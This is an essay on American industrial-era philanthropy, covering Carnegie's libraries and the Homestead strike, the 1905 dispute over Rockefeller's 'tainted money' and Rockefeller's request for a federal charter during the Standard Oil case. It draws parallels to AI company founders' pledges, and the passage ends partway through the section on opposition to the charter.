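# Industrial-era philanthropy as a response to political backlash, and what it predicts for AI fortunes

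## Foundations, political hostility and how to tell whether giving answers it

Industrial-era philanthropy in the United States was the giving by people who made or inherited the great fortunes in oil, steel, finance and retailing between the Civil War and the Great Depression. The best-known donors were the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil. Others included Margaret Olivia Sage, a financier's widow, and Julius Rosenwald of the mail-order firm Sears Roebuck. Their money paid for public libraries, research universities and medical schools, and much of it went into foundations, which hold a fortune and give it away over time.

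These donors gave while the political system was turning against the sources of their wealth. The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906 and won an order for its break-up in 1911. During the case, Rockefeller's advisers asked Congress, without success, to incorporate his foundation. New York State granted the charter in 1913, the year Congress enacted the first modern income tax. Owners may have given to calm their enemies, who may have attacked the gifts as another display of power. Or the gifts and the attacks may both have resulted from the size of the fortunes and had little effect on each other.

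The issue is current again because the owners of AI companies, whose wealth also attracts calls for taxes and regulation, are committing some of it to public purposes. Soskis and Katz (2016), in *Looking Back at 50 Years of U.S. Philanthropy*, consider precedents useful guides to long-term trends but warn that they can also "make the past too familiar".

### What a foundation is and who controls it

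A private foundation is a tax-exempt charity funded by one donor, family or company. It usually holds its money as an endowment, a fund that it invests. David Hammack and Helmut Anheier, in Brookings' *Foundations in the United States* (2016), call foundations incomplete institutions. A foundation can hold, invest and distribute money but generally relies on universities, hospitals and other grantees to do the charitable work.

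Someone who gives a million dollars to a hospital gives up most of the say over how it is used. If the money goes into a foundation instead, the donor has committed it to charity without settling which charities will get it, when, or on what terms. Under present law, the donor gets the tax benefits when the money enters the foundation, even if no recipients have been chosen. Federal rules now require a foundation to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, but the early foundations had no such requirement.

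A foundation's board controls it. The donor normally picks the first trustees, writes the statement of purpose and may sit on the board. When Rockefeller first signed over Standard Oil shares for a foundation, in 1909, he named as trustees his son, his son-in-law and his philanthropic adviser Frederick Gates, according to *Democracy & Philanthropy*, the Rockefeller Foundation's own centennial history (Abrahamson, Hurst and Shubinski, 2013). A board that owns voting shares in the donor's company can vote them, so a donor can give away the wealth and keep much of the power that came with it. A donor can also divide the shares, as the Ford family did when it kept the voting stock of the Ford Motor Company and gave its foundation stock of another class (Hall, 2013, *Philanthropy, the Nonprofit Sector & the Democratic Dilemma*). Family control weakens with time, and strangers will eventually run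 a foundation that is meant to last for ever.

American foundations date from the years after the Revolution, before Carnegie and Rockefeller. The Brookings chapter describes them as important throughout the nineteenth century, particularly in building the Protestant denominations. The foundations created around 1900 were new in the breadth of their purposes. In *Philanthropy in America* (2011), reviewed by McCully (2012), the historian Olivier Zunz calls the "general purpose foundation" a "genuine American invention". The purpose of Rockefeller's foundation, for example, was to promote the well-being of mankind throughout the world.

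Such breadth had been legally unsafe in New York, where many of the largest fortunes were. Samuel Tilden, a former presidential candidate who died in 1886, left most of a multimillion-dollar estate to trustees for whatever charitable, educational and scientific purposes they thought best. His nephews sued, and the court voided the gift, partly because Tilden had named no specific charitable purpose. Lawyers and reformers then campaigned to change the law, and in 1893 New York passed an act protecting such open-ended gifts. Katz (2006), in *Policy Issues*, explains that these gifts appealed to donors because a narrow trust goes out of date as society changes, whereas a board with a general mandate can keep choosing new purposes. Critics disliked that freedom because nobody outside the board could know in advance how it would use so large a sum.

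### Three pressures on a fortune

Public hostility, the most diffuse pressure on these owners, took the form of hostile journalism, strikes, sermons against accepting "tainted money" and speeches in Congress. Hammack (2015) points out in *Philanthropy and Historical Research* that Mark Twain and Charles Dudley Warner, in *The Gilded Age* (1873), used the word "philanthropist" only for characters they exposed as frauds. Former president Rutherford Hayes complained in his diary in 1888 of "a government of corporations, by corporations and for corporations". Relief from this pressure would mean that newspapers softened their coverage, colleges and churches took the money without a fight, and candidates could no longer win votes by attacking the donor.

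Antitrust law was more specific. The Sherman Act of 1890 allowed the government to sue trusts, which were combinations of companies under one control. Relief would mean that officials never brought a suit or later dropped it, or that the remedy left the company whole. In 1910 some opponents of Rockefeller's bill said a gift might bring this about, because charities that lived on a company's dividends would protest whenever the government moved against it. However, a break-up order leaves a company's owners holding shares in the pieces, so an owner can lose an antitrust case and stay rich.

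Taxation came last. Before 1913 the federal government relied overwhelmingly on excise taxes, which fell disproportionately on poorer households. Duquette (2019), in *Founders' Fortunes and Philanthropy*, records that the new income tax at first reached less than 1% of households, at rates of no more than 15%, and that Congress raised the top rate to 67% in 1917 to pay for the First World War. That year Congress also created the charitable deduction, which lets donors subtract gifts to charity from their taxable income. The deduction applies only to the money donors give away, so a donor who wanted lower taxes on the rest would have to persuade Congress separately.

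Giving that eases one of these pressures may not ease another. Voters may be grateful for a library and still want its donor to pay income tax, and a judge who admires a university may still rule that its benefactor's company broke the law.

### Motive, effect and durability

People who argue about whether philanthropy "worked" as an answer to hostility tend to conflate three questions: why the donor gave, whether the gift changed any political outcome, and whether the resulting accommodation lasted. Each needs its own evidence. Whether the gift did any good is a separate question, because a campaign against hookworm can cure people whatever its sponsor hoped to gain.

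The best evidence of motive is private correspondence and the order of events. Duquette uses the order of events to reject the popular theory that the great donors were avoiding tax, since Carnegie and Rockefeller had both begun their philanthropy before the federal income and estate taxes existed. The argument is sound but limited, because donors may act on fear of a tax before it exists. Congress had already passed an income tax in 1894, with an exemption for charities, and the Supreme Court struck it down the following year. Carnegie at least is an unlikely tax avoider, since his 1889 essay urging the rich to give also called for heavy taxes on large estates. The order of events also limits the theory that donors were responding to political hostility. Rockefeller gave to charity out of his wages as a teenager, long before he had any public enemies, so hostility cannot explain why he started.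 It could still explain why his later gifts grew, why they took the form of a national foundation, or why his staff wanted the newspapers to notice them.

It is harder to show that a gift had an effect, because that requires identifying a particular verdict, vote or statute and giving some reason to think it would have gone differently without the gift. The obvious method is to compare large givers with owners who gave little. James B. Duke's American Tobacco Company is a rough match for Standard Oil. The Supreme Court ordered the break-up of both in May 1911, but Duke did not create his large endowment until 1924. One pair of companies proves little, but anyone who believes that Rockefeller's giving softened the law has to explain why Duke, who had given much less by then, fared about the same.

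Giving may also increase political hostility. In Hall's account, the use of private wealth in public affairs has repeatedly aroused popular opposition, which has led to regulation. If Hall is right, some of the hostility that historians describe as the background to philanthropy was a response to the giving itself.

A settlement is a lasting arrangement in which the state permits or subsidises private giving on certain conditions. Its durability can be measured by how long it took before someone seriously tried to rewrite those conditions, and by how much survived. Stanley Katz, in Grantmakers in the Arts' *Criticism of Foundations*, counts a congressional investigation roughly every twenty years since the 1910s, with critics sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. *The Private Foundation's Topsy Turvy Road in the American Political Process* (Byrnes, 2004) studies the debates over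 tax exemption from 1864 to 1969 and concludes that their core had changed little since the 1850s to 1870s.

The cycle does not always repeat. Hall himself finds that the wave of foundations built on computing fortunes provoked no comparable outrage in Congress, chiefly because conservatives, once among the leading critics, had by then taken up philanthropy as a political tool of their own. Whether a settlement held also has to be judged term by term, because its terms can change at different times. The 1917 deduction works today much as it did at the start, but Congress sharply tightened the rules for foundations in 1969.

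### Why historians think the donors gave

The oldest explanation is religious duty. Katz writes that most of the great entrepreneurs fervently believed their Protestant faith obliged them to act as stewards of their wealth and use a considerable part of it for others. This fits Rockefeller, a Baptist who had given millions of dollars to church missions and other charities by the late 1880s. It fits Carnegie much less well, and Katz describes Carnegie's essay as remarkably secular. Religious duty also doesn't explain the form of the giving, since a devout man could have kept paying for missions and chapels. In fact, evangelicals complained that Carnegie's and Rockefeller's money drew colleges away from their denominations.

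A second school explains large-scale philanthropy by the size of the fortunes. The country had about 100 millionaires in the 1870s and more than 40,000 by 1916, according to figures McCully takes from Zunz, and the richest had more than they could spend or hand out through local charities. Gates once counted 50,000 requests to Rockefeller for money in a single month. He is said to have shouted at his employer that the fortune was "rolling up like an avalanche" and would crush the family unless Rockefeller distributed it faster than it grew. Katz calls the result a move from retail to wholesale giving, with a permanent staff choosing what to fund. This convincingly explains why Rockefeller needed an organisation, but it explains less well why he gave the surplus away when he could have left it all to his heirs.

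Duquette argues that the donors gave at least partly to gain prestige and to reshape society permanently by building institutions. He rules out tax as a motive and finds pure altruism hard to square with how ruthlessly the same men did business. Because he reaches his conclusion by elimination, it is plausible but not proven. Zunz puts less weight on the individual donor. He presents philanthropy as a product of the same organisational revolution that created the large corporation, and stresses the partnership between rich men and reform-minded professionals in universities, local government and the courts. *The Hand That Feeds*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, objects that the poor are silent in this story and appear only as recipients.

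The remaining explanation is political protection, which has a narrow and a broad form. In the narrow form, the donor was shielding himself and his company. Hammack writes that Carnegie felt compelled to answer the charges of greed and hypocrisy against millionaires. Hall reports that many people saw the Rockefeller Foundation as "a transparent attempt to buy public favor", but that is evidence of what the public believed, not of what Rockefeller intended. Better evidence comes from Gates, a close adviser in Rockefeller's office, who wrote that even the defeat of the bill for a federal charter "cannot but raise up friends to Mr. Rockefeller". At least one close adviser therefore had the political benefit in mind. However, Gates was arguing for a public fight over the charter, and by then the decision to give had been taking shape for years.

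The broad reading comes mainly from Barry Karl and Stanley Katz, whose joint work includes *The American Private Philanthropic Foundation and the public sphere 1890–1930* (1981). In Katz's summary for Grantmakers in the Arts, wealthy Americans saw socialism in Europe and set out to prevent it at home. They thought that a complex society needed planning but that government should not do it, so they created foundations to plan privately. On this view the donors were protecting an economic order, so losing an antitrust case would not mean that their giving had failed. Parmar, in *The "Big 3" Foundations and American Global Power*, goes further, arguing that the Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations shaped American political culture and helped to extend American power abroad. His claim is about what the foundations did over many decades, so it could be true even if their founders did not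 plan it.

One man can give for all of these reasons at once, but each predicts a different pattern. A donor moved by duty should give steadily in good years and bad, while one disposing of a surplus should give more as his liquid wealth grows. A donor seeking status should favor large, permanent institutions, and one seeking protection should give, or announce gifts, when lawsuits and bills are pending. Rockefeller's record contains some of each pattern, so the timing and form of his gifts are better evidence about a political motive than the fact that he gave.

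Foundations paid for part of the literature about them, so it calls for some caution. Hall reports that after the congressional investigations of the 1950s, the largest foundations organised a long defence of their record that included support for favourable scholarship, and that several published accounts of their own good work. Hammack is just as wary of the critics and finds that some complaints from the right rested on partial and unpersuasive evidence. Gates's remark about raising up friends is more credible because it appears in Abrahamson and colleagues, an official foundation history, and a foundation has little reason to advertise such a remark.

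### Main events, 1889–2026

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Carnegie publishes his essay "Wealth" |
| 1890 | Congress passes the Sherman Antitrust Act |
| 1906 | The federal government sues Standard Oil |
| 1910 | The bill for a federal charter for the Rockefeller Foundation reaches the Senate |
| 1911 | The Supreme Court orders the break-up of Standard Oil; Carnegie founds the Carnegie Corporation |
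| 1913 | New York charters the Rockefeller Foundation; Congress enacts the income tax |
| 1914 | The Ludlow killings take place in the Colorado coalfields |
| 1915 | The federal Commission on Industrial Relations holds hearings on foundations |
| 1916 | Congress enacts the estate tax |
| 1917 | Congress adds the charitable deduction |
| 1936 | The Ford family creates the Ford Foundation |
| 1952–1954 | Two House committees investigate foundations |
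| 1969 | Congress passes the Tax Reform Act |
| 1998 | The federal government sues Microsoft |
| 2000 | The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation takes shape |
| 2025–2026 | AI companies and their founders commit shares and pledges to public purposes |

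## Carnegie's giving and the fight over tainted money, 1889–1909

Andrew Carnegie published his reasons for giving in June 1889, before he had given away most of his money, so readers can check his record against them. "Wealth," his essay in the *North American Review*, is now usually known as *The Gospel of Wealth*. It began with the political problem of keeping rich and poor on good terms while industry made a few men enormously rich. He proposed that the rich keep the right to make their fortunes and accept a duty to give them away.

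### The argument of "Wealth"

Carnegie first defends the concentration of wealth. When a master and his apprentices made goods by hand in a small shop, they lived almost as equals, but their goods were crude and expensive. Factories made better things more cheaply, and Carnegie thinks labourers now have more comforts than landlords had a few generations earlier. He admits that the change also did harm. An employer of thousands cannot know his workers, competition forces him to hold down their pay, and the two sides come to distrust each other. He still thinks the benefits outweigh the harm. He argues that the talent for running a large business is rare, and that people who have it will inevitably earn more than they can sensibly spend. He dismisses socialism because it would first have to change human nature.

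A rich man can leave his surplus to his family, leave it to the public in his will, or give it away while he is alive. Carnegie rejects large inheritances because they tend to ruin the heirs and mostly serve family pride. He distrusts bequests because courts and executors often thwart the dead man's wishes, as the fight over Samuel Tilden's will had shown. He also thinks bequests deserve little gratitude, since the donor would have kept the money if he could have taken it with him. Carnegie therefore favours giving during life. He argues that the rich man should live modestly, provide moderately for his dependants and treat everything else as a trust fund that he manages for the community.

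Carnegie also wanted heavy taxes on large estates. He praised Pennsylvania for taking a tenth of most estates and Britain for proposing higher rates on bigger ones, and he suggested that the state take at least half of a millionaire's fortune at death. He mainly wanted the tax to push rich men into giving sooner. This was consistent with his belief that a millionaire would spend the surplus better than the public could, because the tax applied only once the millionaire could no longer manage the money.

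The weakest step in Carnegie's argument is the claim that the man who made a fortune is the best person to give it away. Carnegie supports it by observing that using wealth well takes at least as much ability as acquiring it. Even if he is right, this shows only that giving is difficult. A man who knows how to make cheap steel may not be good at choosing between a library and a hospital. Soskis explains in *Both More and No More* that Carnegie thought posthumous giving wasted the skills a man had honed in business. But those skills depend partly on correction, because a manufacturer who misjudges his customers loses money. A donor may not get that correction, since a town may thank him even if he has misjudged its needs.

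Carnegie's library programme is a fair test, and it depended heavily on his private secretary, James Bertram. LHRT News' *Libraries and Librarians* (2026) describes how Bertram read the applications, set the size of the grants and negotiated the designs. Wasteful building plans frustrated him so much that in 1911, after consulting people who knew more about libraries, he printed design notes and pressed towns to follow them. The programme worked well in many respects, but much of the skill came from a salaried administrator and his advisers, and a public commission could have hired the same people.

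Carnegie's argument about wages also has a problem. He calls wages the highest form of distribution because people earn them. But he argues that if the manufacturer Peter Cooper had paid his workers the money he spent on the Cooper Institute, a free school in New York, they would have wasted much of it "in the indulgence of appetite". He wrote that even the poorest could be made to see this. Yet he had already said that competition forced employers to keep wages down. An employer with enough left over to endow a college could have paid more, but chose to spend the money differently. Carnegie's own workers were fighting him over pay three years later.

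### Homestead and the workers' objection

The contract between Carnegie's company and the steelworkers' union was due to expire in 1892. At the Homestead mill, near Pittsburgh, skilled men's wages rose and fell with the price of steel but could not drop below a fixed floor. The company wanted to lower that floor by about 15%, according to the Battle of Homestead Foundation's *The Battle of Homestead Strike*. Brecher's *The Homestead strike, 1892* reports that the pay scale the company proposed in January would have cut union members' wages by 18%. The underlying question was whether the company would keep dealing with a union at all. The company made an offer, refused to negotiate and stopped production on 28 June.

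Carnegie had left for Scotland in May, and his partner Henry Clay Frick was in charge. Carnegie later tried to distance himself from what happened, but PBS quotes a message in which he assured Frick, "We are with you to the end." Frick built a fifteen-foot fence around the mill and hired 316 guards from the Pinkerton detective agency. He paid them $5 a day, which Macmillan's history textbook puts at more than twice the average Homestead wage.

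The guards arrived by barge before dawn on 6 July, and workers met them at the riverbank. They fought a gun battle until the Pinkertons surrendered, and a crowd then beat them. Historians commonly count seven workers and three guards dead, although a reviewer in The New York Review of Books says some standard accounts have the number of strikers wrong. The state militia took over the town within days, and the company restarted the mill with strikebreakers. The union gave up in November. Carnegie's company then cut wages, eliminated jobs and imposed a twelve-hour day.

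The public sided with the workers at first. Macmillan's *The American Promise* describes a congressman who accused Carnegie of "skulking in his castle in Scotland". Some of that sympathy faded after the guards were beaten and an anarchist with no connection to the union tried to kill Frick. Critics were already weighing the libraries against the strike. *March 18, 1889*, a Newspapers.com article on the first Carnegie library in America, quotes an editorial writer who thought ten thousand libraries would not make up for the lockout.

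The dates suggest that Carnegie's libraries were not penance for the Homestead strike of 1892. American Heritage's *Rich Man's Burden and How Andrew Carnegie Unloaded It* (2025) traces his unease about a life spent making money to 1868. He offered Pittsburgh a library in 1881 and published his essay in 1889. DPLA's *Funding Carnegie Libraries* dates the programme's expansion across the country to after 1898, which is late for an emergency response to the strike. Guilt or a wish to improve his reputation may still have led him to give more.

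Workers continued to cite Homestead when they opposed Carnegie's gifts. When he offered New Castle, Pennsylvania, $50,000 for a library in 1901, the local street railway workers' union passed a resolution against it, which History Matters' *Looking a Gift Horse in the Mouth* reprints. The working man, the union wrote, "does not want charity but justice". The members argued that the money was part of what Carnegie had taken from the people who produced it, and that those people could have owned a library without charity if he had paid them in full. They wanted him to give to the widows and orphans of Homestead instead, and they feared that children who used his library would grow up thinking that dependence on charity was natural.

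The dispute is over what Carnegie owed his workers. Showing that libraries are useful does not settle it, because money can be well spent and still belong to somebody else. If a fair wage is whatever an employer must pay to fill his mill, he owed them nothing more. The unionists thought the men had earned a larger share of what they made, and that Carnegie had used armed guards to keep it from them. His prediction that the poorest could be brought to agree with him had failed, at least in New Castle. The unionists there were streetcar workers, so the grievance had spread beyond the steel mills.

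### How a library grant worked

When a town wrote to Carnegie asking for a library, Bertram replied. According to *Andrew Carnegie's Surprising Legacy*, a History.com article, the town had to give its population, explain why it needed a library and identify a publicly owned site. Carnegie paid for the building, usually about $2 to $3 per resident. The town normally bought the books and had to promise to provide at least a tenth of the gift's value every year for salaries and running costs.

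On those terms, New Castle would have had to provide the land and spend $5,000 a year in return for its $50,000 building. The town would have matched Carnegie's spending after ten years and tripled it after thirty. At 5% interest, a permanent commitment of $5,000 a year is worth $100,000 at the outset, twice the gift. Carnegie's offer was therefore something like a matching grant in which the town paid the larger share and the building was known as a Carnegie library.

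The upkeep rule required a city to be willing, and legally able, to tax itself. Pittsburgh turned down the $250,000 that Carnegie offered in 1881 because officials believed they had no power to spend taxes on a library. They changed their minds in 1886, and Carnegie raised the offer to $1 million for a central library and four branches. The rule kept the libraries public and protected them from neglect after they opened. It also let opponents defeat a gift in a council vote or a referendum.

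Nationwide, 225 communities declined Carnegie's offer of a library grant, according to Carnegie Libraries in Iowa's *Declined Carnegie Grants*, citing the library historian George Bobinski. Carnegie paid for more than 1,600 public library buildings in the United States, or about seven for every refusal. The share of communities that refused was higher than this ratio suggests, because some large cities received several buildings each.

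*Carnegie Denied* (Martin, 1993), which draws on local newspapers, public archives and Carnegie's correspondence, found that objections to how Carnegie had made his money were rarely the reason for the refusals. Some local authorities doubted that they needed a library, some could not legally raise the tax, and some residents did not want to pay it. Others disliked helping Carnegie build monuments to himself.

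*Carnegie Libraries* (Julian 2024) records that Carnegie and his foundation approved eight grants in West Virginia, but communities accepted only four. Bluefield and Williamson could not meet the conditions on upkeep or a site. Charleston's leaders thought $45,000 was too little for the library they wanted. In Wheeling, labour leaders defeated the bond levy for a $75,000 library by campaigning on the deaths at Homestead, and boasted that Wheeling was the one place on earth where Carnegie could not buy a monument.

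Wheeling also suggests why the count of refusals may understate labour's hostility. Its voters formally rejected a bond levy, and voters in other towns could have opposed a tax out of both thrift and anger at Carnegie. Towns with strong unions may never have applied. Even so, well over a thousand communities took the money, and many of them had industrial workers among their voters.

Economists have since used the towns that refused grants to measure the libraries' effects. Berkes and Nencka (2019), in *'Novel' Ideas*, compared recipients with towns that had won preliminary approval and then rejected the grant, and found that the libraries increased local innovation. Karger, in *The Long-Run Effect of Public Libraries on Children*, linked the grants to census records. Children in towns that received a grant got 0.10 more years of schooling on average, and as adults they were less likely to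 do manual or factory work. Their wages were no higher, but their income from other sources was 4% higher. These modest benefits support Carnegie's belief that libraries helped people to rise, but they don't show that the same money would have done less good as wages.

### Rockefeller's $100,000

In March 1905 the American Board of Commissioners for Foreign Missions, the missionary society of the Congregational churches, announced a gift of $100,000 from John D. Rockefeller. Its magazine reported the news with "joyful surprise" in an item headed *A Great Gift*. Within a week a group of Congregational ministers formally protested.

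Rockefeller had already given at least that much to thirteen or more organisations, according to *Faith in Money* (Libson 2016), a history of missionary fundraising that draws on the board's archive. But his reputation had worsened. Between 1902 and 1904 the journalist Ida Tarbell published a long series in *McClure's Magazine* on how Standard Oil used collusion, corruption and intimidation to drive out its competitors.

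The best-known protester was Washington Gladden, a pastor from Columbus, Ohio, who had published an article titled "Tainted Money" ten years earlier. He put his case to the board's annual meeting in Seattle that September. *Mission Board Votes Down Gladden* (1905), a report in the Portland *Oregonian*, prints much of the speech. Gladden objected to gifts that came with public recognition, because they tied the church to the giver. He was happy to take anonymous gifts and did not want anyone to investigate the coins in a collection plate. He pointed out that the board already chose whom to approach, since it would never ask a big gambler or a liquor seller for money. He also thought that nobody could earn half a billion dollars in one generation by serving society, so he saw such a fortune as evidence of injustice.

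Gladden also claimed that the gifts had a political effect. He told the delegates that recipients of certain large gifts had since stopped commenting on where Rockefeller's wealth came from. The Nebraska Independent raised the same suspicion in 1905 under the headline *Hush Money*. Neither offered much proof, but such silence would benefit the donor and leave little evidence.

Josiah Strong, a minister and reformer who had written a best-selling book on American Protestantism, took up the New Castle unionists' argument. He wrote to the board that a man has no right to give away what is not rightfully his, and that nobody has a right to accept it. He warned that working men would conclude that the church condoned how their employers treated them.

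James Barton, the board's foreign secretary, replied that a charity could not investigate how each donor had earned his money. If it questioned a million dollars, it would have to question a single dollar too. He argued that anyone who moved money from bad hands into the service of God was doing good, and that money itself "can never be evil". Libson finds that most of the protesters agreed with this last point. They objected to the association with Rockefeller, which Barton's reply largely missed. His worry about investigating every donor was more serious, but Gladden had an answer to it, since a charity can decide whom to ask for money without inspecting every gift it receives.

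It then came out that the board had asked Rockefeller for the money. The Associated Press had quoted Barton as calling the gift "unsolicited", although he had spent more than a year courting Rockefeller and his advisers. Rockefeller's adviser Frederick Gates was furious, because an unsolicited gift looked like an attempt to buy public favour, and he demanded a correction. Barton eventually published their correspondence. The disclosure helped Rockefeller, who had not pushed his money on the church, and hurt the board, which had sought out the man its own ministers were denouncing.

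An earlier gift shows how much it mattered that the board had asked Rockefeller for money. In 1879 the board received about $1 million from the estate of Asa Otis, a merchant who had made most of his fortune from the slave economy, and Libson finds no record of any objection. Unlike Rockefeller, who was alive, notorious and still president of Standard Oil, Otis was dead and little known, and the board had not approached him.

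The board kept the $100,000. In a survey of its voting members that August, 192 of 245 approved of the board's principles without reservation. Nearly a third of the ministers had reservations, compared with 6% of the laymen, many of whom were wealthy donors. In Seattle the delegates applauded Gladden warmly and then shelved his resolution. Only ten people stood against the motion to shelve it.

Gladden lost the vote and the board kept the $100,000, but he got much of what he wanted because the minority's opposition prevented later gifts. Barton and Gates had meant the $100,000 to be the first of a series of annual gifts, which would have raised the board's income by about a tenth. When Barton wanted to ask again in 1906, the board's governing committee stopped him because it feared that angry Congregationalists would set up a rival society. Barton considered resigning.

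*Mission Work*, a newspaper report from May 1905, states that Rockefeller's fellow Baptists had accepted $200,000 from him for their missions, that another $100,000 was on offer, and that their treasurer openly said officers had asked for the money. The following year, a group of child-welfare reformers in Denver reportedly refused $5 million. According to the Record-Herald's *Rockefeller Millions for Children Spurned* (1906), Rockefeller made the offer to Judge Lindsey of the city's juvenile court while hiding from deputy sheriffs who wanted to subpoena him as a witness, and Lindsey decided to turn it down.

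Libson, following the historian Benjamin Soskis, thinks the dispute taught Rockefeller to keep more control over his giving and pushed him towards foundations. This explanation is plausible, though the dispute was only one of several causes. A donor who gives directly to a church needs it to accept him publicly, and its members can embarrass him. A foundation run by trustees he chose cannot refuse his money and can make grants in its own name.

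### Leaving the steel business

Two months into the missions dispute, the cartoonist Frederick Opper drew Rockefeller and Carnegie for the Washington *Evening Star* and remarked in the title on the strange difference between them. He had reason to wonder, since men had died in a battle at Carnegie's mill, yet towns were still competing for his libraries.

Part of the explanation is that Carnegie had left the steel business. In 1901 he sold his company to a group led by the banker J. P. Morgan, who merged it with its rivals to form U.S. Steel. Carnegie took his share, worth more than $200 million, in bonds, which paid him interest but gave him no vote. Anyone angry about steel prices or the new company's treatment of its workers could now blame Morgan and his managers. Rockefeller had stopped running Standard Oil from day to day in the 1890s, but he kept his shares and the title of president,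 so the public still held him responsible for what the company did.

In his 1889 essay, Carnegie had excused men who died with their capital still tied up in a business. That exception no longer applied to him after the 1901 sale, which made nearly all of his fortune available to give away, so by his own rule he would die disgraced if he kept it.

It is hard to say how much the sale helped Carnegie's reputation. Ernsberger (2016), in *Andrew Carnegie*, judges that the bloodshed at Homestead did him little harm, but there are other possible reasons for that, including his libraries and the lack of a Tarbell to write the history of his company. Selling the company avoided new grievances, but it didn't satisfy the unions. New Castle's streetcar workers passed their resolution within weeks of the sale, and both they and Wheeling's labour leaders were protesting about what had happened in 1892.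 In March 1905, a cartoon in *Life* magazine still showed Carnegie on the same pew as Rockefeller, among robber barons at Sunday school beneath the words "thou shalt not steal".

Congress, meanwhile, was friendly to both men's charities. In 1903 it chartered Rockefeller's General Education Board, which supported schools and colleges, especially in the South. In 1906 it chartered the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, which paid pensions to retired professors. Each charity had a fairly specific educational purpose, and neither charter restricted or protected the donor's business. The federal government sued Standard Oil later in 1906, so Rockefeller's charter evidently gave him no immunity.

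By 1909 the gifts had won over recipients much faster than they had won over organised labour or reformers. Town councils and mission boards needed the money and lost something by refusing it. Unions wanted recognition and better pay, and reformers wanted the government to restrain the trusts, but Carnegie's libraries and Rockefeller's mission gifts provided neither.

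## Rockefeller's request for a federal charter during the antitrust case, 1906–1913

In March 1910 Rockefeller's advisers asked Congress to incorporate a foundation that could spend his money on almost any good purpose, anywhere in the world. Senators, unlike the mission boards, lost nothing by refusing him and might even gain votes. The government had been suing to break up Standard Oil for more than three years, so Congress and the President had to consider his proposed gift while the case against his company was still in court.

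### The lawsuit and the plan

President Theodore Roosevelt ordered an investigation of Standard Oil in 1905, and the Justice Department sued in a federal court in Missouri in 1906. The ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911* lists the defendants as Standard Oil of New Jersey, 70 of its companies and its most important officials. Standard Oil of New Jersey was a holding company, meaning it owned the shares of the firms that refined, moved and sold the oil. The government argued that putting so many firms under one owner restrained trade and created an illegal monopoly. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)* says the government's filing ran to about 12,000 pages and covered 40 years of business. In 1909 the Missouri court ordered the company to dissolve, and the company appealed to the Supreme Court.

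Rockefeller and his advisers worked on the foundation during the same years. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Precursors to a New Philanthropy, 1892-1913* dates the detailed planning to 1907 and names Rockefeller, his son John D. Rockefeller Jr., Frederick Gates and the family's lawyer, Starr Murphy, as the planners. On 29 June 1909 Rockefeller signed a deed giving the future foundation 72,569 shares of Standard Oil of New Jersey, worth more than $50 million. If the plan had gone through at once, the foundation would have begun as a large shareholder in the company that the government was trying to dissolve.

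| Date | Case against Standard Oil | Foundation plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | Roosevelt orders an investigation | Gates urges Rockefeller to set up a large permanent philanthropy |
| 1906 | The Justice Department sues | |
| 1907–1908 | The case proceeds in Missouri | Planning begins; Murphy drafts a bill |
| June 1909 | | Rockefeller signs over the shares |
| November 1909 | The Missouri court orders dissolution | |
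| March 1910 | The government files its Supreme Court brief | Senator Gallinger introduces the bill |
| Early 1911 | The Supreme Court has yet to rule | The family offers concessions; the Attorney General objects |
| May 1911 | The Supreme Court upholds the dissolution | The family has put the bill on hold |
| April 1912 | | A House committee approves a new bill |
| January 1913 | | The House passes the bill |
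| March 1913 | | The session ends without a Senate vote |
| May 1913 | | New York grants a charter |

### Why the family went to Congress

Murphy found little practical difference between a federal charter and one from New York. He thought a New York charter would be easy to get, but might become harder if Congress had already refused one. On legal grounds, then, it made sense to apply to New York first.

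Gates preferred Congress because he wanted a public fight. Abrahamson and colleagues quote him as willing to put the charter in the arena and "let the wild beasts fight over it". He thought Rockefeller's enemies would look bad if they tried to stop a man from giving away his own money. He also hoped a fight would make reporters write about Rockefeller's generosity, which he said those enemies never mentioned. Since the family's lawyer saw no great legal advantage in a federal charter, Gates's reasoning is good evidence that the choice of Congress was partly political.

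Seeking a federal charter had other attractions. The foundation was meant to work across the country and abroad, so a national charter suited it. Congress had readily chartered Rockefeller's education board in 1903, and Rockefeller had since earned some goodwill in Washington by helping to stop the financial panic of 1907. His son's father-in-law, Nelson Aldrich of Rhode Island, was the most powerful man in the Senate.

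But Aldrich was losing influence to the progressive wing of his own party, and he never introduced the bill. The family turned to Jacob Gallinger of New Hampshire, chairman of the Senate's committee on the District of Columbia, who introduced it on 2 March 1910. A week later the Justice Department filed its thousand-page brief asking the Supreme Court to dissolve Standard Oil. The timing was probably accidental, because Rockefeller Jr. had been trying to get the bill introduced since before the 1908 election, but many people found it suspicious.

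### What the opponents feared

The bill allowed the foundation to promote "any and all of the elements of human progress". Critics asked what would stop the trustees from deciding that monopoly was one of those elements and spending the money to defend Standard Oil. A Republican senator from the West thought he had seen this happen at Syracuse University. John Archbold, Standard Oil's president, was a major donor there and led its board of trustees. The university's chancellor defended the company and attacked Roosevelt's efforts to regulate corporations. The senator had only one example, but it resembled Washington Gladden's complaint that recipients of Rockefeller's money had stopped criticising him.

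Gallinger took seriously the fear that charities that depended on Standard Oil dividends would protest against any government action. He replied that the education board already held nearly $53 million from Rockefeller and that none of its beneficiaries had spoken out against the lawsuit. This was a good answer to the fear of open protest, but a weaker one to the Syracuse example, in which a university had apparently become friendlier to the company without any organised campaign.

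The bill's most stubborn opponent was Weldon Heyburn, a Republican senator from Idaho with close ties to big mining companies. He believed that the foundation would "perpetuate the Standard Oil Company" and help the Rockefeller estate avoid tax. The United States had no federal income or estate tax in 1910, but several states taxed inheritances, and the states were considering a constitutional amendment to allow a federal income tax. Heyburn also opposed the main reforms of the period, including the eight-hour day, child welfare laws and the direct election of senators.

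Labour was therefore on the same side as a senator who voted against most of what it wanted. Abrahamson and colleagues write that Murphy had little hope of persuading labour's supporters or businessmen whom Standard Oil had hurt. New Castle's streetcar workers had demanded justice instead of charity in 1901, and no clause in a charter could satisfy that demand.

Newspapers also objected. The *Washington Post* predicted "life positions, easy work, and big pay" for the people who handled the money. The *Springfield Republican* warned that the foundation would monopolize charity, because every other charity would depend on its approval. Some businessmen feared that the gift would take capital away from industry.

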